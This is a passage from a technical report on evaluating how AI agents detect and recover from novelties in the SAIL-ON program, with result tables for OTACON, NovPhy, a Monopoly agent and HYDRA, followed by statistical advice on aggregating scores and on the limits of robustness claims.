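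OTACON builds a statistical model of normal days and uses it to calculate the surprisal of each new reading, −log *p*, where *p* is the reading's probability under the model. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 100 gives a surprisal of 4.6, and 1 in 1,000 gives 6.9. A single high value means little because people occasionally do unusual things, such as cooking at 3 a.m. OTACON therefore feeds the surprisals to a change-point detector, which estimates the probability that their distribution has shifted.

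When that probability passes a threshold, OTACON declares novelty. If accuracy has fallen, it then retrains its classifier at intervals, replacing old training examples with new ones. Holder and colleagues found that retraining on novel data alone gave poor accuracy and slower adaptation.

The table shows how well OTACON detected each novelty. The last column is a restricted mean that counts each miss as 160 days, roughly the length of the novel phase, and leaves out trials with false alarms.

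| Novelty | Correctly detected | False alarm | Missed | Delay in detected trials (days) | Delay including misses (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 83% | 103.0 | 151 |
| 2. Resident's routine jumps months ahead | 94% | 3% | 2% | 13.5 | 17 |
| 3. Data from a different resident | 90% | 2% | 8% | 6.5 | 19 |
| 4. One room's sensors stop working | 17% | 1% | 82% | 95.2 | 149 |
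| 5. Visitors in the home | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6. Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 32% | 36.5 | 81 |
| 7. Resident pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 13% | 18.7 | 38 |
| 8. Daily activities run faster | 22% | 0% | 78% | 48.2 | 135 |

OTACON appears to detect the different resident twice as fast as the change of routine, but the order reverses once the misses count.

The next table gives the recovery scores. The first column of figures estimates how much of its normal accuracy the baseline kept, calculated as ONRP × (1 − OPTI) ÷ OPTI. The result is approximate because the published scores are averages over trials.

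| Novelty | Baseline's accuracy after the change, as a share of normal | INRP | ONRP | OPTI | APTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra sensors | About 101% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2. Later routine | About 82% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 3. Different resident | About 82% | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 4. Sensors off | About 102% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5. Visitors | About 60% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
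| 6. Cold | About 105% | 0.98 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 7. Pretended outings | About 95% | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 8. Faster activities | About 100% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Four of the eight novelties (the extra sensors, the missing sensors, the cold and the faster activities) did the baseline no lasting harm. OTACON detected these four at rates of 17% to 57%, compared with 87% to 94% for the others. The lower rates are partly by design, because OTACON monitors the classifier's accuracy as well as the sensor data. The evaluators predicted that the extra sensors would do no harm. Both agents also kept their accuracy when a room's sensors were switched off, although the evaluators had expected this to affect performance immediately.

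Most of OTACON's late detections of harmless novelties were probably real, rather than false alarms that happened to come after the change, though some took more than three months. There were no control trials, but the false-alarm figures provide a rough check. Novelties 1, 4, 7 and 8 all used the same home, and OTACON raised only one false alarm in their 360 trials, which contained about 14,000 normal days. At that rate, chance would produce an alarm in about 1% of novel phases, but OTACON declared novelty in at least 17%. This check assumes that false alarms do not become more common later in a trial.

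### Where OTACON's detection and recovery differ

Visitors were the easiest novelty for OTACON to detect, within a day on average, but the hardest to recover from. Its overall accuracy stayed 8% below the baseline's normal level. OTACON has to label the resident's activity, but its classifier cannot tell which person set off a sensor. Holder and colleagues suggest that a future version could add a hidden variable to its model when adaptation stalls. Retraining still clearly helped, since OTACON was about 1.5 times as accurate as the baseline when visitors were present.

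With the cold, OTACON missed the change in about a third of trials, yet its overall accuracy was 16% above the baseline's normal level. Holder and colleagues attribute such gains to the additional sensor events, which give the agent more chances to recognise an activity. The baseline also benefited slightly. After the change, OTACON started level with the baseline and finished about 17% ahead, so it gained something from adapting even though the novelty did little damage.

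The apparent link between detection and recovery depends on the recovery score used. Across the eight types, the detection rate has a correlation of about 0.8 with OPTI and about −0.1 with ONRP, though neither figure is precise with so few types. A novelty that badly hurts the baseline's performance is easy to notice and leaves OTACON more room to outperform the baseline, which raises both the detection rate and OPTI.

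OTACON's developers had also tuned its classifier further than the baseline's, and it was usually more accurate before the change. It was still 2% to 3% ahead under novelties 1 and 4, which it rarely detected, so a lead of that size under other novelties is not evidence that it adapted.

A harder novelty sometimes took less time to overcome. When the resident pretended to go out 18 times a day instead of 6, OTACON's accuracy fell further but recovered in fewer days, probably because it had more examples to learn from.

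Holder and colleagues also tested a method called IDEAL, which retrains the classifier after every day of the trial without waiting to detect a novelty. OTACON came close to IDEAL on most novelties, fell somewhat short on novelties 4, 6 and 8, and beat it when the resident changed. Holder and colleagues suggest that IDEAL overfitted to one resident or the other. Another possible explanation is that IDEAL keeps the old resident's data for longer. It starts with about 50,000 training examples and keeps the latest 100,000, so if it gained 300 a day, it would not begin to discard that data until about day 167. OTACON starts replacing the data soon after it detects the change. IDEAL is therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit on performance.

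IncKS, the drift detector that raised many false alarms in another of the homes, did better than OTACON at detecting the cold. It was correct in 90% of trials, compared with OTACON's 57%, and had a shorter delay and slightly fewer false alarms. After IncKS's default settings failed, Holder and colleagues tuned it, apparently on the same trials used to score it, so its scores may overstate its performance.

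### People and agents in NovPhy

Gamage and colleagues compared 11 agents with 47 human players on 40 combinations of novelty and physical task. The players were unpaid volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced at Angry Birds. Each volunteer played ten trials and said after every task whether they had noticed a novelty. The agents played 40 trials per combination.

Gamage and colleagues designed the novelties and ran the tests themselves. Three agents follow hand-written rules, one shoots at random, and seven can learn or search for solutions. These seven have no detection scores because the evaluators told them when the novelty began. Four of them are versions of DQN, a reinforcement learning agent, and Relational, a similar agent with a module for relationships between objects. The Offline versions keep their training fixed, while the Online versions continue to train. Two more,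 labelled Adapt, add a component built for novelty. The seventh, Naive Adapt, tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works.

These figures are averages over the eight novelties:

| Player | Correctly detected trials | Pass rate on the final novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 84% |
| DQN Adapt | Told | 44% |
| Relational Adapt | Told | 44% |
| DQN Online | Told | 19% |
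| Naive Adapt | Told | 18% |
| Relational Online | Told | 16% |
| DQN Offline | Told | 15% |
| Relational Offline | Told | 13% |
| Eagle's Wing (rules) | 45% | 13% |
| Datalab (rules) | 45% | 10% |
| Random | 28% | 2% |
| Pig Shooter (rules) | 15% | 1% |

With ordinary retraining, DQN Online passed only 4 percentage points more of the final tasks than DQN Offline, which did not learn during the trial. The added component raised the pass rate by another 25 points.

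Much of the remaining gap comes from two novelties. When the slingshot moved to the other side or gravity was upside down, people passed 97% and 92% of the final tasks, while the two Adapt agents passed almost none. Gamage and colleagues explain that these agents aim with a trajectory planner supplied by the testbed, and its calculations are wrong under both novelties. The random agent, which doesn't aim, had the highest pass rate of any agent under inverted gravity, at 3%. Without these two novelties, the averages would be 80% for people and 58% to 59% for the Adapt agents. The scores therefore depend on the agents' tools as well as their ability to learn, and the agents date from 2023 or earlier.

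Although NovPhy's design makes detection easy, the agents detected fewer than half of the changes correctly. They monitored only their own pass rates, which hardly change if an agent already fails most normal tasks. Pig Shooter's results were so similar before and after the change that it had little to detect.

The length of the normal phase also favoured the people, who faced one to four normal tasks before the novelty, while the agents faced up to 40. If a player had a 5% chance of a false alarm on each normal task, and every length were equally likely, that player would reach the novelty without a false alarm in 88% of the human trials but only 41% of the agent trials. But people had only four novel tasks in which to notice the change, while the agents had 40. People usually noticed the change in the first novel task, so they were almost certainly the better detectors, but the difference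 between 96% and 45% does not reliably measure how much better they were.

People did not always need to detect a novelty to recover from it. When the upward air current grew stronger in the tasks that needed a single force, players adapted equally well whether or not they reported a novelty. They only had to adjust their aim slightly. In some other combinations of task and novelty, such as rolling tasks in which the current pushed objects down instead of up, players who took longer to notice the change also tended to pass fewer tasks.

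### The Monopoly agent and its competitors

An outside team, which DARPA funded separately, used hidden novelties to test the agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built at Arizona State University and Tufts University. In each 100-game trial, the agent played against three copies of a rule-based baseline. The tested agent looks only one step ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position. When it notices that rents, dice probabilities or other quantities in that estimate have changed, it updates them.

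The evaluators compared it with other SAIL-ON teams. The figures below are averages over the easy, medium and hard novelties in each group.

| Games | Correctly detected: agent | Correctly detected: best competitor | Games won: agent | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute novelties, such as changed rents | 85% | 63% | 75% | 59% |
| Class novelties, such as new kinds of property | 45% | 21% | 55% | 54% |
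| Representation novelties, such as reordered properties | 39% | 12% | 78% | 59% |
| All novelties | 56% | 32% | 70% | 58% |

The agent was much better at detecting novelty than its competitors, but this didn't noticeably increase its lead in games won, which was about 13 points before the novelties and 12 points after. Both it and the best competitor kept about 90% of their normal win rates, so its advantage after the change seems to come mostly from already being better at Monopoly. If the best competitor was a different team in different rows, the comparison somewhat understates the agent's lead, because no single competitor would have matched all the results in that column.

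Results also varied widely around the averages. The agent won 94% of games with the medium attribute novelties, far more than normal, so those changes probably helped it. With the hard class novelties, it won 29% and the best competitor won 43%. This was the only setting in which a competitor won more games than the agent. The evaluators kept the details of the novelties secret, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

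Win rates also depend on the opposition. In a separate test, two copies of the agent played against each other and a baseline agent, and won about 41% and 39% of the games. The agent's strength had not changed, but each copy now faced an equally strong opponent.

### HYDRA's repairs to its own model

HYDRA's developers, at the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, tested it themselves. Mohan and colleagues chose public novelties that they expected its adaptation method to detect and handle, so the results show what the method can do in favourable cases, not how often it would cope with unexpected ones.

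HYDRA plans with an explicit model of its environment, in which quantities such as gravity and mass are separate numbers. It simulates its own actions in the model and measures how far the prediction differs from what happened. If the difference exceeds a threshold, HYDRA tries to repair the model by changing one or more of the numbers in fixed steps and rerunning the simulation. It favors small changes that make the prediction consistent with the observations.

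In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after seven of 30 episodes and averaged the results over ten trials. HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes. A DQN agent that continued to train fell to about 20% and took 300 episodes to reach about 40%. In one example, HYDRA correctly repaired its model by adding 9 to the cart's original mass of 1.

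The repair was also easier to find because the developers had given HYDRA a list of numbers it could change, including the cart's mass, the pole's length, gravity and the force of a push. Every CartPole novelty they tested for adaptation changed one of these. An agent with the same method would have no direct repair for a novelty its developers had not represented in the model, such as a new force.

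Tests of HYDRA with stronger gravity show the difference between robustness and adaptation. When gravity doubled, HYDRA's score hardly changed and it attempted no repair. At about four times normal gravity, it attempted one repair in 30% of trials and did only slightly worse. At about eight times, the pole became uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept searching for a repair although none existed. A recovery score for that condition would measure the difficulty of the task rather than HYDRA's ability to adapt.

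In Angry Birds, recovery was slower and less regular. After an increase in gravity, HYDRA's performance recovered by the 28th of 30 levels, about 20 levels after the change, and recovery time varied considerably across the five trials. Another novelty required a change of plan, because hitting the lower pig first caused a collapse that shielded the upper one. HYDRA eventually passed about half the levels when it could try its targets in a different order, but its success rate fell to zero when it could not.

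HYDRA also benefited from a helpful change in a Minecraft task, in which breaking an object began to yield two to five times as many logs as before. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions.

Mohan and colleagues report detection as the area under the curve (AUC) instead of as correctly detected trials. The AUC is the chance that HYDRA's error in predicting the reward is larger on a randomly chosen novel shot than on a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Angry Birds, the AUC was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and 0.86 to 0.87 for characters that helped the pigs, but only 0.53 to 0.55 for five other novelties, including a new type of block and a storm. HYDRA has a separate monitor for unfamiliar objects, which should catch some of these, but it misclassified a new orange bird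 as a red one, although HYDRA could still play the level.

### The PolyCraft architecture and Coltrane

Goel and colleagues' architecture for PolyCraft, a test domain based on Minecraft, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas evaluated the agent. As with OTACON, the evaluators co-wrote the paper with the agent's main developers but worked at a different institution.

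*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to recognise changes immediately if they affect its task, and then to characterise them from very few observations. If the system ignores harmless novelties as intended, each one counts as a miss and lowers its CDT.

### Comparing the results

The table summarises the evaluations with published figures above.

| Evaluation | Who ran it | Novelties hidden from developers | Trial | Detection | Performance after the change |
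|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTACON, smart homes | WSU | Yes | 29–49 normal days, then novelty until day 200 | CDT 17–94%, false alarms 0–11% | ONRP 0.92–1.18 |
| NovPhy, people | Gamage and colleagues | Not applicable | 1–4 normal tasks, 4 novel | CDT 96% | Final pass rate 84% |
| NovPhy, rule-based and random agents | Gamage and colleagues | Rule-based agents built for an earlier competition | 1–40 normal tasks, 40 novel | CDT 15–45% | Final pass rate 1–13% |
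| NovPhy, learning and searching agents | Gamage and colleagues | Not stated | 1–40 normal tasks, 40 novel | Told of novelty | Final pass rate 13–44% |
| Monopoly agent | Outside team | Yes | 100 games, novelty from a varying point | CDT 32–90% | Win rate 29–94% |
| HYDRA, CartPole | Mohan and colleagues | No | 7 normal episodes, 23 novel | No CDT | About 100% of maximum after 6 episodes (heavier cart) |
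| HYDRA, Angry Birds | Mohan and colleagues | No | About 7 normal levels, 23 novel (gravity test) | AUC 0.53–0.91 per shot | Recovered by level 28 (gravity test) |

The CDT figures for OTACON, NovPhy and the Monopoly agent follow the same rule, but readers can't rank the agents by them because the novelties and the number of normal instances differ. HYDRA's AUC is not comparable with any of them because it describes single shots. An agent that combined evidence from many shots could detect a novelty reliably even with a modest AUC.

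The last column mixes several scales. OTACON's ONRP is measured relative to a baseline's normal accuracy, the NovPhy and Monopoly figures are absolute success rates, and HYDRA's figures are relative to the best possible score or to its own earlier performance. In NovPhy, the pass rates of learning and rule-based agents are not directly comparable, because only the learning agents knew when the novelty had begun. Comparisons are sounder between agents that faced the same novelties under the same conditions, such as OTACON and its baseline, DQN Adapt and DQN Online, or the Monopoly agent and its competitors.

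## Combining scores across trials, novelties and domains

An evaluation as large as Pinto and colleagues' produces 900 trial records per agent, which the evaluator has to reduce to a few scores. The precision of those scores depends mainly on how many different novelties the trials cover, and a careless average can hide the results on the novelties that matter most.

### The uncertainty of a single score

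CDT is a proportion, so its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and multiplying it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. Pinto and colleagues' Agent B had a CDT of 54% over 50 trials of novelty 8. The standard error is 7 points and the margin is 14, so the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 68%.

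The formula fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Agent B raised no false alarms in those 50 trials, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be above zero. A better method is to find how high the true rate could be before a record of no false alarms becomes unlikely. If the agent raises a false alarm in a share *q* of trials, it has a (1 − *q*)^50 chance of raising none in 50. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is 5.8%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 5.8%, for normal phases of the same length. Similarly, Agent B's perfect CDT on novelty 14 shows only that its true CDT is above about 94%.

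To compare two agents, the evaluator should run both on the same trials, with the same switch points and random seeds. Suppose both agents detect the novelty correctly in 29 of 50 trials, only the first does in 1, only the second does in 9, and neither does in 11. Their CDTs are 60% and 76%. If the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the margin on the 16-point difference is 18 points, so the agents might be equally good. Miller's paired method uses the difference between the agents on each trial, which cuts the margin to 12 points and shows that the second agent is better.

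Comparing agents separately on every novelty also makes false positives more likely. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator runs 18 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 60% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

### Why 900 trials can be a sample of 18

Repeated trials with one novelty show how well the agent handles that novelty. They say little about how it would handle another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the general mistake as pseudoreplication: treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. It gives a standard formula for the damage:

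design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of trials per novelty, and ρ is the correlation between the results of trials with the same novelty. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

Pinto and colleagues published Agent B's CDT for six novelties: 54%, 60%, 74%, 96%, 100% and 100%. The ρ estimated from these figures is about 0.25, so with 50 trials per novelty the design effect is about 13, and 900 trials give about as much information as 68 independent ones. For Agent A, the four published figures (0%, 0%, 44% and 84%) give a ρ of about 0.6, so 900 trials are equivalent to only about 30 independent ones. Both estimates are rough because Pinto and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their measures.

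A simple remedy is to calculate one score per novelty and treat those scores as the data. Suppose an agent's average CDT over 18 novelties is 81%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between novelties, as in Agent B's six results. The margin of error is then about 10 points, whereas treating all 900 trials as independent would give 2.6 points. The same problem arises when language models are tested with several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

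Even the wider margin may be too narrow. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for clustered standard errors at about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that the usual intervals perform poorly on small grouped samples. It favours a Bayesian model that estimates each group's success rate together with the overall rate around which the group rates vary.

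Adding trials per novelty soon does little to make the average more precise. In the example above, going from 50 trials per novelty to 500 would reduce the standard error of the average only from 4.9 points to 4.8. Spreading the original 900 trials over 90 novelties, with ten trials each, would reduce it to 2.4. However, each novelty's score would be much less precise, since ten trials can leave a margin of error of 31 points.

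The right sample size therefore depends on the question. The last column of the table below gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero observed failures, at 95% confidence. For the second and third rows, the evaluator must first define success, for example as a CDT of at least 80%.

| Question | What to count | Sample | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent detect this novelty? | Trials | 50 | 5.8% |
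| Does it succeed on novelties from this generator? | Novelties | 18 | 15% |
| Does it succeed in other domains? | Domains | 3 | 63% |

These limits hold only if the evaluator drew the sample at random. Pinto and colleagues describe their novelties as matching published theories of novelty, which suggests they chose them deliberately. SAIL-ON's domains were not a random sample, so the 63% is best read as a sign of how little we can learn from three domains. To lower the limit for novelties to 5%, the agent would have to succeed on all of 59 randomly drawn novelties.

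### Dividing before or after averaging

Recovery scores compare two performances, so the evaluator can either calculate a ratio for each trial and average the ratios, or average the performances first and then divide. The results can differ considerably. In this example, the baseline had one bad run of normal levels:

| Trial | Agent's pass rate after the change | Baseline's normal pass rate | Ratio | Share |
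|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.54 |

The mean of the ratios is 1.50, so the agent appears to do 50% better than the baseline's normal level. The ratio of the means is 0.60 ÷ 0.60, or 1.00. Pinto and colleagues calculate a share for each trial and then average the shares, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The mean share is 0.54, while the share calculated from the average pass rates is 0.50.

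The error tends to favour the agent, because a baseline score that is too low raises the ratio more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. If the baseline's true pass rate is 60% and each trial has ten normal levels, an agent that passes 60% of novel levels will have an average ratio of about 1.09 instead of 1.

Within one novelty, it is therefore better to average the scores before dividing. Averaging raw scores across domains would let a game scored in thousands of points outweigh one scored from 0 to 1, so each domain needs its own ratio. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for complicated estimators. A ratio from grouped trials is a complicated estimator, so the evaluator can bootstrap it by repeatedly drawing a new set of novelties from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The evaluator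 then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Delay scores have a similar problem because they use only correctly detected trials. Agent B detected novelty 8 in 27 trials, after an average of 52.9 levels, and novelty 14 in 50 trials, after an average of 4.3 levels. The average over all 77 detections is 21 levels, but the average of the two novelties' scores is 29. Pooling the trials gives more weight to whichever novelty the agent detects more often, which is usually the easier one.

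### Averages that hide a failure

An agent with a CDT of 90% on seven types of novelty and 0% on the eighth averages 79%, the same as an agent that scores 79% on every type. The first agent would be useless to a user who expects the eighth type.

Published results vary almost this much. OTACON's CDT averaged 59% over the eight types of smart-home novelty, but it was above 85% for four types and below 25% for three. Only its result for the cold, 57%, was near the average. Evaluators should therefore publish a score for each type, with the number of novelties and trials used to calculate it, and report the worst result beside the average.

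An agent's worst result is partly bad luck. If its true CDT is 80% on all 18 novelties, its lowest observed score with 50 trials each will typically be about 70%. Repeating the worst novelty with fresh trials shows whether the weakness is real. Chance is not a plausible explanation for Agent A's result on novelty 1. It correctly detected the novelty in none of its 50 trials, so its true CDT there is very probably below 6%.

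An agent's worst score tends to fall as the evaluator tests more novelties, so comparing worst scores is fair only between agents that faced the same set. If the sets differ in size, it is more useful to compare the share of novelties on which each agent scores below a fixed level.

The worst cases for detection and recovery need to be reported separately, because they can involve different novelties. OTACON's lowest detection rates were for harmless novelties, while its worst recovery was from visitors, which it detected almost at once. A reader who saw only the worst CDT would focus on the harmless novelties and miss the poor recovery from visitors.

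### Why difficulty cannot yet set the weights

To fairly give agents more credit for handling difficult novelties, an evaluator needs to know how difficult each novelty is before seeing the agents' scores. The SAIL-ON program did not find a way to determine this. Holder and colleagues list among its lessons that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty in advance, and that the difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

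The program labeled novelties easy, medium or hard, but the labels are too loose to serve as weights. In Monopoly, the evaluators assigned them within each type of novelty, so a "hard" change of attribute may not be as hard as a "hard" new class. The labels' meaning also varies between sources. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) applies them to both detection and accommodation, while an expanded version of that work, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), applies them only to accommodation.

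In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to predict a novelty's difficulty. They let 50 randomly acting agents play Angry Birds levels with and without a novelty and collected every sequence of shots that passed a level. Their measure rises if the novelty removes solutions or moves the remaining ones further from the old ones. They sorted 12 novelties by this measure, then tested agents built to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty.

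The agents passed 39% of levels with the "easy" novelties, 39% with the "medium" ones and 22% with the "hard" ones, so the measure distinguished the hard group but not the other two from each other. Across the 12 novelties, the correlation between predicted difficulty and the change in pass rate is about −0.70, but it weakens to about −0.26 without two extreme cases, one that cut the pass rate by 35 points and one that raised it by 20. Nikonova and colleagues attribute two misclassifications to the randomness of the sampling agents or the small number of sampled levels, and expect that using more agents or levels would help.

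In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) measure how hard it is to detect objects that look normal but behave differently, such as wooden blocks with extra bounce. For each level, they work out which objects a bird can reach and which hits would make the altered object move in a revealing way. Changed friction, for example, shows only when the object slides. A level is difficult if few of the possible shots would reveal the change, or if even the most informative shots take a long time to reveal it.

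A test of the measure used 20 human players and three novelties. Players detected all three most often in the levels rated easy and least often in those rated hard. When the pigs fell more slowly than usual, every player noticed in the easy levels and none did in the hard ones. The physical change was the same throughout, so a single difficulty label for "slow pigs" would have meant little. The method assumes a player with perfect knowledge of normal physics, and it doesn't account for the size of the change, so doubling an object's mass counts the same as tripling it.

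### Complexity and edit distance

Doctor, Task and colleagues approach the problem through the domain. They distinguish complexity, which describes the space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge posed by a particular novelty within that space. Complexity has an intrinsic part, which exists whatever agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills. The expanded version proposes three kinds of measure:

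- Dimensionality is the size of the problem, such as the number of possible states. As a power of ten, this is about 6 for ordinary CartPole, 24 for the three-dimensional version and 60 for a Minecraft task.
- Sparsity describes how rare successful strategies are.
- Diversity describes how varied the information is, usually measured by entropy.

Doctor and colleagues calculated at least some of these for several games and three standard datasets. This shows that the measures can be calculated, but not that they predict how agents will perform. One of their cases suggests that the measures may not. Raising gravity in CartPole from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared roughly halved a DQN agent's average performance, but the share of action sequences that succeed, their measure of sparsity, fell only from 0.117 to 0.112. The number of possible states did not change, and the entropy of the observations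 fell.

The figures are also hard to compare between domains. In CartPole, a lower sparsity figure means success is rarer. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a higher figure means more of each image is empty background. Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always more difficult, or only on average.

They also describe an agent-based measure that comes closer to capturing difficulty. It is the size of the smallest agent that can reach a given performance. In CartPole, they trained DQN agents under one gravity, tested them under another and recorded how many layers the network needed. Stronger gravity required more layers, while weaker gravity made less difference. The result applies to one family of agents, and obtaining it requires training many of them.

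Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring novelty by how much the agent would have to rewrite its model of the world. The evaluator takes the shortest adequate models from before and after the novelty, and divides the size of the edit between them by the length of the new model. If the old model takes 1,000 bits and the new one needs the same 1,000 plus 250 more, the distance is 250 ÷ 1,250, or 0.2. The theory uses the length of the shortest possible program, which no procedure can compute in general, so in practice the evaluator would have to approximate it, for example with file compression.

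Alspector suggests that the edit might be estimated by subtracting one length from the other, but this would miss some large changes. If rooks and bishops swapped their moves, the new rules would be as long as the old ones, so the distance would be zero even though a chess program would have to relearn much of its play. The examples, which include what scientists had to learn about the coronavirus, are only illustrations, and Alspector states that experimental tests remain to be done.

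### Hard to handle but easy to notice

Even a reliable measure of difficulty would need separate versions for detection and adaptation, because the novelties that do the most damage are often the easiest to notice. Holder and colleagues give the example of a Go opponent who adopts an unfamiliar strategy. The agent can tell from its losses that something has changed, but it has little experience to help it work out a defence.

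Pinto and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Agent A usually detected novelty 15, which ruined its score, but never correctly detected novelty 1, which was neutral. Agent B needed about 8 levels to detect novelty 15 and about 44 to detect novelty 1.

If an evaluator gave novelty 15 a high weight because it is hard to play through, Agent A's average CDT would rise because the agent noticed something obvious. Until separate measures exist, equal weights are easier to defend. The evaluator can still show how severe each novelty was by reporting the baseline's performance loss beside the agent's scores. That figure depends on the baseline and is available only after the trials, but anyone can check it.

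## What the scores can and cannot certify about robustness

An agent that recovers from changes its designers never saw may look ready for surprises in general. To reach that conclusion from the scores, an evaluator has to make four claims, each broader than the one before:

1. The agent did well on the novelties in the test. The trial records show this directly.
2. It would do well on other novelties from the same generator. This follows, within statistical limits, if the evaluator drew enough novelties at random.
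3. It would do well on changes that the generator cannot produce. The scores contain no direct evidence for this.
4. It would cope with unforeseen changes in real use without causing serious harm. For this, real changes would also have to arrive as they do in the trials, and the scores would have to count harm. Usually neither is true.

A good result therefore supports a claim about novelties like those the generator produces, in that domain and under that protocol. OTACON's scores, for example, measure how it handles one abrupt, lasting change in data from four homes, when it can get the correct labels for up to half of the sensor readings. They are a poor guide to how it would handle a resident's gradual loss of mobility, or a home where nobody supplies labels.

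### No known odds for the unforeseen

Holder and colleagues point out that true open-world tasks are those nobody has considered yet, even in a simulation. Kejriwal, in *Explore open-world learning at the edge*, calls evaluating open-world systems a conceptual challenge because they must handle situations that are "genuinely and structurally unexpected". But any novelty in a test is already in a file that a person or a program wrote.

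Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which nobody knows the odds. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) applies the idea to AI and explains that new events in an open system can be statistically unrelated to anything that came before. An evaluator can draw novelties at random from a generator, but not from everything that might happen.

Suppose an agent copes with 95% of a generator's novelties, and we guess that 70% of the changes it will meet in use resemble them. Its overall success rate could be from 66.5%, if it fails on all the other changes, to 96.5%, if it copes with all of them. More trials would make the 95% more precise but would not narrow this range.

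*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) uses four nested spaces to describe the problem. The smallest is the task itself. Around it are the things the system can represent, then the things its designer knows about, and finally everything possible, which is presumably unbounded. A good test novelty is outside what the agent can represent but inside what the evaluator knows, while an unforeseen change is outside both. Dietterich adds that large models trained on very broad data can represent nearly everything people know, though not always reliably. Evaluators therefore have less room to find novelties that are new to such a model, and success on the remaining ones may show broad knowledge more than an ability to adapt.

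### What generators leave out

Novelty generators reflect their designers' ideas about what might change. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) call the novelties of expert-guided generators "limited and biased". Their program instead starts from an abstract description of a domain, written in the language that Molineaux and colleagues developed, and can automatically change the rules of the world or how starting positions arise. Molineaux and colleagues describe the supply of novelties as infinite.

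The program can generate infinitely many novelties and still miss some kinds, because it can change only what the description of the domain contains. If a description of Monopoly leaves out the time players take to move, the program will never generate a novelty that involves slow players.

In Bercasio and colleagues' process, people also choose from the output. The program generates about 100 novelties, and a developer picks one that looks promising, builds it into the game, and keeps it if it significantly changes a baseline agent's performance. Finding, building and testing a novelty takes two to four hours. All six novelties made this way for the shooting game ViZDoom hinder the player by draining health or ammunition or by turning the player around. They are disruptive, cutting the baseline agent's win rate from 99.1% to between 0% and 52.6%, but they are not very varied.

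Selecting novelties by their effect on the baseline's score also removes changes that cause harm the score doesn't measure. If a warehouse robot is scored only on how many boxes it delivers, a novelty that makes it scrape the shelves without reducing deliveries would be discarded as unimportant.

SAIL-ON's organisers had several replies to the charge that designers can anticipate a test, including the firewall between evaluators and agent designers. The firewall stopped designers from preparing for particular novelties, but it did not hide the types of novelty. Chadwick and colleagues list Loyall, Mohan and Musliner, whose teams built agents, as members of the working group behind the novelty hierarchy, so designers helped write the classification used to organise their own test. Chadwick and colleagues also say that the hierarchy may not cover every possible novelty.

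Requiring several domains is a stronger safeguard against narrow tricks, but the interactive domains were all simulations with a clear score.

The military domain brought the tests closer to one intended use. Its novelties include decoy missile launchers, sensors that send false data and no-fire zones, all of which planners already worry about. Chadwick and colleagues began with fixed missile ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km for the easy, medium and hard versions, and planned to replace them with bell curves centred on the same values. The curves would add variety, but they would not describe how often a real enemy extends its missiles' range, or by how much.

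### Changes that the trials do not contain

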